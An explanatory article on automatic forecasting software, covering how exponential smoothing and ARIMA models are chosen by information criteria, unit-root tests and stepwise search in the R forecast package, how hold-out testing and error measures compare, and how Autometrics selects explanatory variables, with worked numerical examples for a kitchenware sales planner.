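# Automatic model building for time series and the decisions that can be left to the software

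## What decisions go into a forecasting model?

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity from past measurements of it at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, hourly electricity demand or quarterly output. The forecaster fits a model, a set of equations relating each value to earlier ones, and runs it forward over the horizon, the number of steps ahead to be forecast. Automatic forecasting software builds the model with little or no human help. It tests the history for a trend or a seasonal pattern, compares candidate models and in some cases picks explanatory variables. How far a firm can rely on this software depends on what decisions a model requires and which of them the software makes at least as well as a person.

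A planner at a kitchenware firm might have five years of monthly sales for one product and need a forecast for each of the next twelve months. A plot of the sales would show four things mixed together. The level is the amount the product currently sells in an ordinary month, say 500 units. The trend is a persistent rise or fall, perhaps 5 units a month. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed number of observations, called the seasonal period, which is 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle. Noise is the variation left over after accounting for the other three.

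Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, note that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition, and that people usually define each as a smoothed version of the series. Two competent analysts can therefore disagree on whether the same sixty months of data contain a trend.

### Two families of model

The simplest forecast, called the naive forecast, repeats the last observation. It is hard to beat when a series wanders without any pattern. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and found a typical error of 0.96 for the naive forecast, against 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Most sales series have more structure, and most attempts to use it rely on one of two families of model.

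Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it every month. The update, as MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives it in slightly different symbols, is

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1 − α)·ℓₜ₋₁

where yₜ is this month's sales, ℓₜ is the new level and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the old level was 500, sales came in at 540 and α is 0.2, the new level is 508, which is also the forecast for next month. The formula amounts to a weighted average of the whole history, with weights that shrink with age. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico tabulate them: with α at 0.2, the last three months get weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, while with α at 0.8 they get 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032, so that almost everything rests on the last two months.

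Exponential smoothing can be extended with a growth term and a set of seasonal terms, each updated in the same way. In *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) count fifteen versions by combining five treatments of trend with three of seasonality. Each version can have errors that add to the forecast or multiply it, which makes thirty models, known together as ETS (error, trend, seasonal).

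The choice of trend matters a lot to the planner. Suppose the level is 500 and the estimated growth is 5 units a month. Ignoring seasonality, a model with no trend forecasts 500 units for the twelfth month, and a model with a straight-line trend forecasts 560. A damped trend, in which growth fades by a tenth each month, gives about 532. For next month, the same three models forecast 500, 505 and 504.5. Sixty months of noisy sales give little basis for choosing between the models on their one-month forecasts, but their twelfth-month forecasts differ by up to 60 units.

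ARIMA models start from differencing, which replaces the series by its step-to-step changes. Sales of 500, 506, 504 and 513 become changes of +6, −2 and +9. The lecture notes *ARIMA Models* show that one round of differencing turns a straight-line trend into a constant, and that subtracting the value from the same month a year earlier removes a fixed yearly pattern. The aim is a stable series, which University of New Mexico's *ARIMA models* describes as roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no pattern that is predictable in the long term. A series that needs differencing to become stable has a unit root. The model then forecasts each change from earlier changes and earlier errors:

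wₜ = c + a·wₜ₋₁ + b·eₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here wₜ is the change in month t, eₜ is the model's error in predicting that change, and c is a constant that gives the series a drift, a constant average change of c/(1 − a) per step. With c = 2, a = 0.5 and b = −0.25, a last change of 6 and a last error of 4 give a forecast rise of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 units. This is an ARIMA(1,1,1) model. The three numbers, called orders, are how many past changes, rounds of differencing and past errors it uses. Hyndman and Khandakar report that many people found choosing the orders subjective and difficult, which made it an obvious thing to automate.

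### Why the best fit is a poor guide

A computer can fit all of these models to sixty numbers almost at once. Choosing between them is harder, because a close fit to the past does not guarantee a good forecast. According to training slides from DHIS2, a health information platform, a model with enough parameters always fits perfectly. A curve with sixty free coefficients would pass through all the planner's points but give nonsense for month 61, because it would overfit, following the noise as well as the pattern. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, identify two faulty assumptions behind the drive for more sophisticated methods. One was that the best-fitting model forecasts best, and the other was that the future would continue the past exactly.

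One remedy is to penalize the model for its parameters. An information criterion is a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every parameter, and the software picks the model with the lowest score. Hyndman and Khandakar use Akaike's criterion, AIC = L* + 2q, where q is the number of parameters and starting values and L* measures lack of fit. For models with additive errors, L* is the number of observations times the logarithm of the sum of squared errors. A straight-line trend adds two parameters, a smoothing constant and an initial slope, which raises the penalty by 4 points. With sixty observations, adding a trend lowers the AIC of the planner's model only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than about 6.4%. The BIC, a stricter criterion, adds the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, here about 4.1, which raises the required cut to about 12.8%. A trend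 that reduced squared error by 10% would therefore be included under the AIC but not under the BIC. The AICc raises the AIC's penalty when the series is short.

The alternative is a hold-out test, in which the planner hides the latest data, fits each model to the rest and compares the forecasts with the hidden data. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) recommends holding back about 20% of the history and at least as many observations as the horizon. With sixty months of history and a twelve-month horizon, both rules give twelve months, which leaves 48 to fit the models.

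However, Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model may win on a single hold-out period only because that period contains an outlier or a level shift. In a rolling-origin test, the planner would fit the models to the first 36 months and forecast the next twelve, then repeat this with the first 37 months, and so on up to the first 48. That gives thirteen tests, but they overlap heavily and cover only 24 different months. Hyndman and Khandakar conclude that there are often too few out-of-sample errors to support a reliable choice, so they usually prefer a penalised measure of fit. But that measure is based on one-step-ahead errors, and the planner needs forecasts up to twelve steps ahead.

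### Measuring the error

A hold-out test needs a way to combine the forecast errors into one number. The mean absolute error is the average size of the error in units sold. It is easy to understand but unsuitable for comparing a product that sells 30 a month with one that sells 2,000. Three measures that put series on a common scale appear often in the forecasting literature.

MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, divides the mean absolute error by the average absolute error of naive one-step forecasts on the historical data. sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and actual values, then takes the mean. OWA, the measure used in the M4 forecasting competition, divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a benchmark called Naive 2, then averages the two ratios. Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats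 the last value and puts the pattern back.

Suppose the planner tests a model on two months, and the naive one-step forecast was wrong by 50 units on average over the history.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Mean absolute error | MASE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 500 | 400 | | | |
| Model's forecast | 530 | 360 | 35 | 0.70 | 8.2% |
| Naive 2 forecast | 560 | 440 | 50 | 1.00 | 10.4% |

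The ratios are 0.70 for MASE and 0.78 for sMAPE, so the OWA is 0.74, which beats the benchmark because it is below 1. The model looks worse on sMAPE because its larger miss was an under-forecast in the month with the smaller actual value.

Each measure can mislead. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, explains that a MASE above 1 need not mean a bad forecast, since the numerator may cover many steps ahead while the denominator covers one. It cites a study in which competitive methods scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. *Forecast Accuracy*, a documentation page for the Yohou software library, interprets a MASE of 0.8 as 20% better than the baseline, which is too simple for a twelve-month forecast. Yohou users also have to set the seasonal period of that baseline themselves. The default is 1, so a planner who forgets to enter 12 for monthly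 data gets a different score. With sMAPE, when the actual is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%. When the actual is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%.

The choice of measure also changes which forecast is best. *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. The ordinary percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value, has an expected value of 71% for a forecast of 3.5, 61% for 3 and 52% for 2. Software that minimises this measure will consistently forecast too low. Mean absolute error has a similar defect for slow-selling goods. If a product sells nothing in most weeks, the forecast with the lowest error is always zero, which is useless for deciding how much to stock.

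### The decisions in order

The planner's model is the outcome of about eleven decisions. In practice people go back and forth between them.

1. What to forecast, and what an error costs. *The forecasting workflow*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, starts from the business decision and derives the variable, the horizon and the level of detail from it. A staffing plan or a promotion plan needs the expected value. Replenishing a shelf needs a quantile, a figure that demand will exceed only with a chosen probability. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from another online textbook, describes defining the problem as often the hardest step.
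2. Which data to use. Recorded sales understate demand in months when the product was out of stock. OTexts allows for dropping old data after a structural change but warns against throwing good data away.
3. Whether to transform the data, for instance by taking logarithms when the seasonal swings grow with the level, and what to do about outliers and gaps.
4. The seasonal period. For monthly sales it is nearly always 12. Hourly data can have a daily, a weekly and a yearly cycle at once.
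5. The candidate models: ETS, ARIMA, a naive benchmark, a neural network.
6. The explanatory variables, if any. The planner knows next year's promotions in advance, but would have to forecast the weather before using it to forecast sales.
7. The structure of the model: whether it has a trend and of what kind, whether it has a seasonal part, how many rounds of differencing and how many past values it includes.
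8. Estimation, meaning the numerical values of α, the starting level and the other parameters.
9. The selection rule, such as the AIC, the BIC or a rolling-origin test with a particular error measure.
10. Combination: whether to use the single winner or an average of several models' forecasts.
11. Final adjustment. A person may know that a large customer is about to leave. *The forecasting workflow* advises making only important adjustments and recording the reason for each.

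Programs that forecast single series usually choose the model's structure, estimate its parameters and apply the selection rule. Many also choose a transformation, and some combine models. They generally need a person to supply the series, the horizon and the seasonal period, and they don't account for outside information, such as the fact that a customer is leaving. Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues (2022), in *Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines*, divide the work into preprocessing, constructing input variables, tuning settings, choosing a method and combining forecasts. All five stages come after someone has decided what to forecast and why. Most of the literature they reviewed automated only two or three of the stages.

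Automating a choice often moves it to the software's developer. In the widely used free R package forecast, one function decides whether a series needs seasonal differencing. According to its documentation, by Hyndman and Razbash, the function by default recommends differencing when a measure of seasonal strength exceeds 0.64, a threshold chosen to minimise MASE on the data of two forecasting competitions, M3 and M4. The planner's product gets a rule that worked well on average for thousands of other series. Whether that is good enough is an empirical question and depends partly on how much the product resembles those series.

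### Why firms wanted automation

The pressure to automate forecasting came from the number of items that needed forecasts. In the years after the Second World War, Robert Brown had to forecast demand for thousands of inventory items in navy warehouses with mechanical calculators, and Makridakis and colleagues credit him with developing exponential smoothing to make that feasible. Hyndman and Khandakar describe a modern equivalent, a business with over a thousand product lines that need new forecasts at least monthly, and perhaps nobody trained to produce them. If an analyst spent twenty minutes on each of a thousand products, the work would take 333 hours a month, or two people working full time. Meisenbacher and colleagues expect the supply of skilled data scientists to fall short of the growing demand for forecasts. Firms also want more forecasts when they are easier to produce. INFORMS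 (2025), the professional society for operations research, reported in its magazine that automation and newer neural network models are enabling organisations to forecast more often.

As Hyndman and Khandakar stress, an automatic forecasting algorithm has to be robust to unusual series as well as accurate, because nobody will look at most of its output. An analyst with one series would notice a forecast of negative sales, but in a batch of a thousand it can go into the purchasing system unnoticed.

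### What "safely delegated" means

Both concerns belong in the test of whether a firm can leave a decision to software. A firm can safely delegate a decision if handing it over raises neither the expected error nor the risk of a very bad forecast, compared with a competent person making the same decision. In symbols, with L for the loss from a forecast and c for a loss that the firm would regard as a serious failure:

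E[L(software)] ≤ E[L(person)]  and  P(L(software) > c) ≤ P(L(person) > c)

The comparison has to vary only who makes the decision. To test the trend decision, for instance, the software and the analyst would use the same data and the same family of models, and their forecasts would be tested on sales figures that neither had seen. The loss should reflect the costs settled in the first decision on the list, and the firm should fix c before it sees the results.

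The second condition can fail when the first holds. In a hypothetical trial on 1,000 products, the software's average MASE is 0.95 and the analyst's is 1.00, but the software's MASE exceeds 3 on 40 products and the analyst's on only 15. The software is better on average but still fails the test, because those 40 products may account for most of the unsold stock. A firm could reasonably let the software decide and have a person check the extreme forecasts, but that arrangement would need its own test.

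"Competent" is the most debatable word in the definition. An analyst who knows the business and has an hour per series sets a higher standard than one who must finish a thousand series by Friday, and many firms have neither. A decision may also meet the definition because it hardly matters. *Error measures* describes two forecasts that differ in accuracy but lead to the same production plan because of logistical constraints. In that case, the firm loses nothing by using the cheaper forecast.

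The planner cannot run this test on one product, because sixty months of data yield only a handful of overlapping trials, far too few to estimate how often something goes badly wrong. The evidence has to come from large collections of series where somebody has compared automatic choices with human ones.

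## How does software choose the structure of a model for a single series?

The best-documented automatic procedures for a single series are the two Hyndman and Khandakar built into the R package forecast, one for exponential smoothing models and one for ARIMA models.

### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is the easier family to automate because it has few candidate models. A three-letter code gives each model's error, trend and seasonal type, in that order. ETS(A,N,A) has additive errors, no trend and an additive seasonal pattern. ETS(M,A,M) has errors that grow with the level, a straight-line trend and seasonal swings that also grow with the level.

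To fit a model, the software runs its updating equations through the history. For monthly data with an additive trend and additive seasonality, the equations are, in slightly simplified symbols:

ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋₁₂) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₁)
gₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)gₜ₋₁
sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁₂

Here ℓ is the level, g the monthly growth and s the seasonal term. Suppose the kitchenware planner's product has a level of 500, growth of 5 and a seasonal term of +40 for the coming month. The model forecasts 545. If sales are 575, the error is 30. With α at 0.2 and both β and γ at 0.1, the level moves to 511, growth to 5.6 and the seasonal term to 43.

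The equations need values for α, β and γ, and starting values for the level, growth rate and seasonal terms. The software picks the values that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model. With additive errors, this amounts to minimising the sum of squared one-month-ahead errors. Most older programs set the starting values by a rule of thumb. Hyndman and Khandakar estimate them together with the smoothing constants and report that this often improves the forecasts substantially.

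The software repeats this for every suitable model and keeps the one with the lowest information criterion. The 2008 version used the AIC, and the current one uses the AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC for k parameters and n observations. This correction is large for seasonal models fitted to short histories. The planner's monthly model without a trend has 15 parameters, including eleven free seasonal terms and the error variance. The figures below are invented, but the scores follow from the formulas.

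| Model for 60 months of sales | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 15 | 54,000 | 683.8 | **694.7** |
| Straight-line trend | 17 | 48,600 | **681.5** | 696.1 |
| Damped trend | 18 | 48,000 | 682.7 | 699.4 |

The trend reduces squared error by 10%, so the AIC selects the straight-line trend and the AICc selects no trend. With this many parameters, the AICc selects a trend only if it cuts squared error by about 12%, compared with 6.4% for the AIC, which makes the AICc nearly as strict here as the BIC. The choice of criterion, which nobody at the firm would notice, determines whether the twelfth-month forecast includes a year of growth.

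Zeros or negative values in a series shorten the list of candidate models because they make multiplicative errors numerically unstable. A single month without sales, for example, leaves only the six fully additive models.

The criterion also selects the error type, which a hold-out test of point forecasts cannot do because additive and multiplicative errors give identical point forecasts when the parameter values are the same. The two types differ in the prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual figure with a stated probability. If the level doubles from 500 to 1,000 units, an error of 30 units stays at 30 with additive errors and becomes 60 with multiplicative errors. A firm that sets its safety stock from the interval would hold quite different amounts depending on the error type.

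Hyndman and Khandakar report that an earlier version of this procedure, with a restricted set of models, did particularly well at forecasting up to about six periods ahead on data from the M and M3 forecasting competitions. It beat every other method in the competitions on short-term forecasts of seasonal series.

### Why ARIMA differencing needs its own test

A seasonal ARIMA model has six orders to choose, written (p,d,q)(P,D,Q) with the seasonal period after them. p is the number of past changes, d the number of differences and q the number of past errors. P, D and Q count the same things at intervals of one seasonal cycle, so in monthly data D = 1 means subtracting the value for the same month a year earlier.

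The AIC can choose four of the six orders (p, q, P and Q), but it fails for d and D because differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes. The likelihood of a model for the planner's sixty sales figures covers all sixty, but after a seasonal difference it covers only 48.

With normally distributed errors of variance σ², each observation adds about log(2πσ²) + 1 to the lack-of-fit part of the AIC. If the typical error is 30 units, that is 9.6 points per observation, so dropping twelve observations lowers the AIC by about 116 points without improving the model. If the planner records sales in thousands, the typical error is 0.03 and each observation contributes −4.2 points, so dropping twelve raises the AIC by about 50. The comparison is useless because it depends on the unit of measurement, and these shifts are much larger than the penalty of 2 points per parameter.

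One can define a likelihood for the undifferenced data by treating the values before the start of the series as having mean zero and a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar object that minimising the AIC on this basis tends to produce too many differences, which harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. For example, if monthly sales vary independently around a fixed level of 500 with a standard deviation of 30, forecasting 500 every month gives a typical error of 30. Differencing the data and forecasting no change, which is the naive forecast, gives a typical error of 30 × √2, or about 42. Hyndman and Khandakar acknowledge that the econometrician David Hendry takes a contrary view. Differencing helps when the average level of a series shifts suddenly, since a forecast built on changes starts from the new level.

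Automatic model-building programs choose the number of differences with a unit-root test, and the result can depend on which hypothesis the test starts from. Most such tests, including the widely used Dickey–Fuller test, assume a unit root unless there is strong evidence against it. A short, noisy series rarely provides strong evidence, so with these tests the software would difference by default. The KPSS test instead assumes that the series is stable, so the software differences only when there is evidence of a unit root.

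In the package's code, by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild (*R/unitRoot.R*), the software takes a difference with KPSS when the p-value is below 0.05, but with Dickey–Fuller when it is above 0.05. If both tests gave a p-value of 0.2 for the planner's sales, the software would leave the series alone with KPSS and difference it with Dickey–Fuller.

The KPSS statistic is

η = ΣSₜ² / (n²s²)

where Sₜ is the running total of deviations from the series average up to month t, and s² is an estimate of the variance that allows for correlation between nearby months. If sales bounce around a constant level, positive and negative deviations cancel and the running total stays small. If sales wander, it builds up. At the 5% level the software takes a difference when η exceeds 0.463. It then tests the differenced series in the same way, and stops at the first insignificant result or after two differences.

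A perfectly straight rising line of sixty points has an η of about 3.1, far above the threshold. The default version of the test checks for stability around a constant level, so a steady rise and an erratic wander both lead to differencing. The user has to select the setting that checks for stability around a straight line.

The software decides on the seasonal difference before it runs the KPSS tests. In 2008 it used the Canova–Hansen test, which assumes that the seasonal pattern is constant over time. The current default is a rule rather than a test. The software splits the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, and computes

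seasonal strength = 1 − Var(remainder) / Var(seasonal + remainder)

with any negative value set to zero. It takes a seasonal difference if the strength exceeds 0.64, the threshold tuned on competition data. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 30 units and is unrelated to the seasonal pattern, the pattern needs a standard deviation of more than 40, since 1 − 900/2,500 = 0.64.

The order of these steps matters because a seasonal difference also flattens a straight-line trend. Growth of 5 units a month becomes a constant difference of 60 units, and the KPSS test may then show no need for a further difference.

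### The stepwise search

Once d and D are fixed, the information criterion can choose the remaining orders. By default, p and q may go up to 5 and P and Q up to 2. That gives 324 combinations, or 648 models if each can have a constant or not. Fitting them all for every product would be slow, so Hyndman and Khandakar search step by step. For monthly data the procedure is:

1. Fit four starting models: (2,d,2)(1,D,1), (0,d,0)(0,D,0), (1,d,0)(1,D,0) and (0,d,1)(0,D,1). Include a constant if the total number of differences is at most one.
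2. Make the model with the lowest score the current model.
3. Try its neighbours. These change one of p, q, P and Q by one, change p and q together, change P and Q together, or add or drop the constant.
4. When a neighbour has a lower score, make it the current model and return to step 3.
5. Stop when no neighbour is better.

The 2008 article gives a maximum of thirteen neighbours, and the updated version that comes with the software gives seventeen. Changing a single order produces eight neighbours, and changing the constant produces one. Raising or lowering p and q together, or P and Q together, produces four more, for a total of thirteen. The updated version probably also includes the four neighbours in which one order of a pair rises while the other falls, for a total of seventeen.

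In a model with one difference, the constant is the drift, so including it makes the forecast keep rising or falling. The search keeps the constant if it improves the score, as it would any other term, although a drift that improves the score may not improve forecasts at longer horizons. The software never includes a constant after two differences, because the forecast would follow a quadratic curve.

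The software rejects any candidate model for which the numerical fitting fails, because a model that is hard to fit is probably a poor one. It also rejects models very close to a unit root. In the model wₜ = a·wₜ₋₁ + eₜ, the root is 1/a, and the 2008 version rejected any root smaller than 1.001 in absolute value. A coefficient of 0.9995 gives a root of about 1.0005, so the model would be rejected. Such a coefficient suggests that the series needed another difference. The same check on the error terms detects when an already stable series has been differenced, because this produces an error coefficient close to −1.

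The model with no past values or errors always passes, so the search always returns a model. With one ordinary difference, this fallback gives the naive forecast, with or without drift. That is sensible for a batch of a thousand products whose forecasts nobody will inspect.

However, the search can miss the best model. For example, it never changes p and P in the same step, so it stops too early if the score improves only when both increase.

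### The Australian visitors example

Hyndman and Khandakar demonstrate both procedures on the monthly number of short-term overseas visitors to Australia from May 1985 to April 2005, a series of 240 observations in thousands of people. The seasonal swings grow as the total rises, but ARIMA models assume errors of constant size, so the researchers themselves decided to take logarithms of the series before starting the automatic search. They did not transform the other three example series.

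In the 2008 article, the function returned ARIMA(1,1,1)(2,0,0) with period 12 and a drift of 0.0110 on the log scale, or growth of about 1.1% a month. The two seasonal coefficients were 0.47 and 0.48, so a month's change in log visitors depends mainly, and about equally, on the changes in the same month one and two years earlier.

The updated article by Hyndman and Khandakar reports a different model for the same series, ARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,2) with period 12 and drift. The text still describes the series as logged, but the drift of 1.4820 shows that the function was fitting the raw numbers. On a log scale, that drift would mean that visitor numbers more than quadrupled every month. In thousands of people, it means 1,482 more visitors each month, or about 356,000 over the twenty years, which is plausible. So when the analyst does not take logarithms, the software fits a model with errors of constant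 size, and its prediction intervals will tend to be too narrow when visitor numbers are high.

The logarithm does not explain the whole change of structure. Quarterly UK car production was untransformed in both versions, yet its model changed from ARIMA(3,1,1)(2,0,1) to ARIMA(1,0,1)(1,1,2). Like the model for the visitors series, it lost an ordinary difference and gained a seasonal one. The two non-seasonal series, bond yields and electricity generation, kept the same ARIMA orders. This pattern suggests that the new rule for seasonal differencing was the main cause.

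In both versions, the exponential smoothing procedure chose ETS(M,A,M). The seasonal terms in this model multiply the level, so the procedure did not need the logarithm. The December term started about 37% above an ordinary month. Whether the analyst has to consider a transformation therefore depends partly on the model family.

### What has changed, and what the fast settings skip

The change log on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, records dozens of modifications since 2008. These are the ones that most affect the choice of structure:

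| Choice | 2008 article | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score | AIC | AICc |
| Seasonal difference | Canova–Hansen test | Seasonal strength above 0.64 |
| Multiplicative trends in ETS | Allowed | Excluded |
| Rejection of near-unit-root models | Roots below 1.001 | Stricter |
| Seasonal difference on very short series | No special rule | None with two cycles of data or fewer |

The developers removed multiplicative trends from the list of models the software considers, which changed its choice for annual US electricity generation from a damped multiplicative trend in 2008 to an additive one now. The forecast for ten years ahead barely moved, from 4,410 to 4,371 billion kilowatt-hours, but the 95% prediction interval roughly doubled in width, from 3,759–5,096 to 3,012–5,730. Removing these models overrode the AIC, which was lower for the older model (628.8 against 634.0), though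 about two points of that gap come from a change in how the software counts parameters.

Updates can also introduce faults. Version 3.23 contained a bug that made the ARIMA function return a model with no structure, ARIMA(0,0,0), about half the time. The developers fixed it in July 2012. A firm that relies on such a function for a thousand products should record which version it used and compare the forecasts before and after an update.

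The defaults save time through two shortcuts, described in the manual for the February 2026 version, *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models* (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The first is a stepwise search, which tries at most 94 models. The second applies to series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12. For these, the software compares candidates using an approximate fit that is quicker than full maximum likelihood, then refits only the chosen model exactly. Only the stepwise search applies to the planner's sixty months, but the visitors series is long enough for both.

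Hyndman and colleagues recommend switching off both shortcuts when there is only one series and time to spare. However, the full search covers only models in which p, q, P and Q add up to 5 or less, a limit the stepwise search doesn't have. By my count, that leaves 96 sets of orders and excludes (2,d,2)(1,D,1), the first model that the stepwise search tries. Someone who wants a thorough search should also raise the limit. According to R Documentation's *Estimate an ARIMA model*, the default limit in fable, a newer R package, is 6, which is just high enough to include that model.

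Accuracy also depends on the implementation. Nixtla, a company that develops forecasting software, wrote a Python version with the same list of settings and tested it on series from the M4 competition. Its version had an average MASE of 3.26 on 4,227 daily series, compared with 4.46 for the R original, and 2.34 on 359 weekly series, compared with 2.58. The gap on daily data is large for two programs that follow the same procedure, but this is the developer's own benchmark, and an average doesn't show whether a few forecasts were very bad.

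### Earlier and commercial systems

Automatic ARIMA modelling is older than the R package. In 1982 Hannan and Rissanen showed how to choose orders with a sequence of ordinary regressions, which are much quicker than full likelihood estimation. TRAMO, a program from the Bank of Spain, builds on their method and looks for the model with the lowest BIC. Time Series Expert, from the Free University of Brussels, is designed instead to reproduce the reasoning of a specialist.

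These two systems do more before the search than the R function does by default. According to Njimi and Mélard's *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*, TRAMO tests whether to take logarithms, fills in missing values and corrects for outliers and level shifts. Time Series Expert also chooses transformations and adjusts for unusual events. Either program could have made the analysts' decision about logarithms for the Australian series.

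Njimi and Mélard ran both systems on 2,829 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M3 competition. For every type of series and horizon, the average sMAPEs of the two systems were within 2.52 percentage points of each other, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. TRAMO was somewhat better on microeconomic series, where its error one quarter ahead was 7.64%, against 10.16% for the other system. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between documented systems, but Njimi and Mélard ran the test after the competition, when the outcomes were already public, and compared the systems only with each other.

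Commercial programs are harder to assess. Hyndman and Khandakar call the ARIMA algorithm in Forecast Pro excellent, but neither its developers nor those of a rival program, Autobox, have published the details. A customer can test the forecasts but cannot check why the program included a trend. SAS has published more about one part of its method. According to its *Forecasting Process Details*, the software first runs quick diagnostic checks to recommend whether to use a logarithm, a trend and seasonal terms, then searches only the models that fit those recommendations. The company warns that the checks sometimes classify a series wrongly, and users can turn them off. If the checks are on and get the trend wrong, the software excludes the right model before the comparison starts.

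### Information criteria against validation

Choosing by a hold-out or rolling-origin test avoids several of the problems above. Such a test can compare models with different numbers of differences, because it measures all their errors in units sold. It can also compare ARIMA with exponential smoothing, which the AIC cannot do. For the electricity series, the 2008 ARIMA model had an AIC of 579 and the exponential smoothing model had 629, but their in-sample errors were nearly the same, and Hyndman and Khandakar warn that the two AICs are not comparable. The test can also use the horizon and error measure that the firm cares about.

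A test on held-back months is noisy. Suppose the planner holds back twelve months and a model's typical error is 30 units. If the errors are independent, the estimate of that typical error has a standard error of about 6 units, or 20%. Two models tested on the same months tend to miss in the same direction, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a real difference of 5% between them would still be very hard to detect. Errors in forecasts several months ahead are also correlated with one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent errors. An information criterion, by contrast, uses all sixty months both to fit the model and to judge it.

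Validation also takes a lot of computation. Thirteen rolling-origin tests of up to 94 candidates require as many as 1,222 fits per product, or over a million for a thousand products. A reasonable compromise is to use the AICc to choose within each family, where its scores are comparable, and a rolling-origin test only to choose between the two or three winners. Fewer comparisons then depend on a small amount of hidden data. With only two or three years of history, even that test has little data to use.

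### Can the list of models be too long?

A larger choice of models does not always give better forecasts. For seasonal data there are far more ARIMA models than the thirty in the exponential smoothing family, yet the exponential smoothing procedure was more accurate than the ARIMA one on the seasonal series of the M3 competition. Hyndman and Khandakar repeat Hyndman's 2001 suggestion that the larger model space harms forecasts by introducing additional uncertainty. They consider the smaller family rich enough for almost all real business and economic series.

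In a large sample, adding a parameter that has no real effect still lowers the AIC about 16% of the time by chance. If the software considers five such parameters and the chances are independent, it will include at least one about 57% of the time. Each one it includes adds estimation error to the forecast, and the prediction intervals don't account for the search that produced the model.

The M3 result is weak evidence for this explanation. The ARIMA models did better on the annual series, and the two families differ in content as well as size. Some exponential smoothing models, such as those with multiplicative seasonality, have no ARIMA equivalent, and they may suit monthly and quarterly business data. Many of the others are special cases of ARIMA. For example, exponential smoothing without trend or seasonality is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model.

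The comparison by Njimi and Mélard bears on the question more directly, because both systems it covers choose among ARIMA models. Time Series Expert fits at most 32 models to a series and TRAMO fits many more, yet their overall accuracy was about the same. The systems differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that trying more candidates makes little difference to accuracy when the selection rule penalises extra parameters.

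## How does software choose which explanatory variables to include?

The procedures described so far forecast a series from its own past. The kitchenware planner may also have data that help to explain sales, such as the product's price, a competitor's price, advertising and consumer confidence, each of which may affect sales immediately or after a delay. Eight such variables, each with its current value and its values in the previous four months, make 40 candidates. Since each candidate can be included or left out, there are about 1.1 trillion possible models, and sixty months of data are too few to distinguish most of them.

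Most methods judge a candidate variable by its t-ratio, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a unit of advertising adds 20 sales and the standard error is 10, the t-ratio will be 2 on average, but in any one dataset it could easily be 1 or 3. Selection is difficult because an irrelevant variable can also have a t-ratio of 2 by chance.

### Starting with everything and deleting

General-to-specific selection starts from a model that contains every candidate variable and removes those that statistical tests do not support. Economists at the London School of Economics developed the approach from the 1960s, selecting variables by hand. David Hendry and Hans-Martin Krolzig automated it in a program called PcGets, and Jurgen Doornik wrote its successor, Autometrics.

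If the candidate variables were uncorrelated, the software could fit the full model once, rank the variables by t-ratio and keep those above a threshold, but real candidates are usually correlated. Suppose sales depend on the gap between the planner's price and the competitor's, and the two prices rise and fall together. Neither price alone would show much relation to sales, though the pair would explain them well. *Statistical Model Selection with 'Big Data'* (Doornik and Hendry, 2014) gives an artificial example with ten relevant, highly correlated variables and 5,000 observations. No single variable had a correlation with the outcome above 0.04. Adding the strongest variable and then the next strongest left neither significant, so a program that adds one variable at a time would have stopped there. All ten were significant at the 0.01% level when included together.

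Autometrics works down from the full model in these steps:

1. Fit the general model and run diagnostic tests. These check whether the errors are normally distributed, have constant variance and are uncorrelated over time, and whether the relationship is linear and stable. If the model fails, the program tightens its significance level and continues.
2. Delete the variable with the smallest t-ratio, refit, and repeat until every remaining variable is significant.
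3. Run the diagnostic tests on the result, and test whether it fits significantly worse than the general model. If it fails either check, go back along the path to the last model that passes.
4. Return to the general model and start a new path by deleting the next least significant variable. Continue until every insignificant variable has started a path.
5. Pool the variables from all the surviving models into a new, smaller general model and search again.
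6. If several models still survive, choose the one with the lowest BIC.

Searching many paths protects against an early mistake. On a single path, the program might delete a relevant variable and then keep two or three others that partly substitute for it.

The code supplement by Doornik and Hendry (2014), *Empirical Model Discovery and Theory Evaluation*, reproduces the output of one search on artificial data for consumer spending. Autometrics estimated 108 of about 134 million possible models and ended with three, all of which included the previous quarter's spending and both current and previous income. One also included current inflation. The other two included the previous quarter's inflation and an output variable, and one of these also had a step in 1973. The program chose the model with current inflation because it had the lowest BIC score, 3.13 compared with 3.20 and 3.21.

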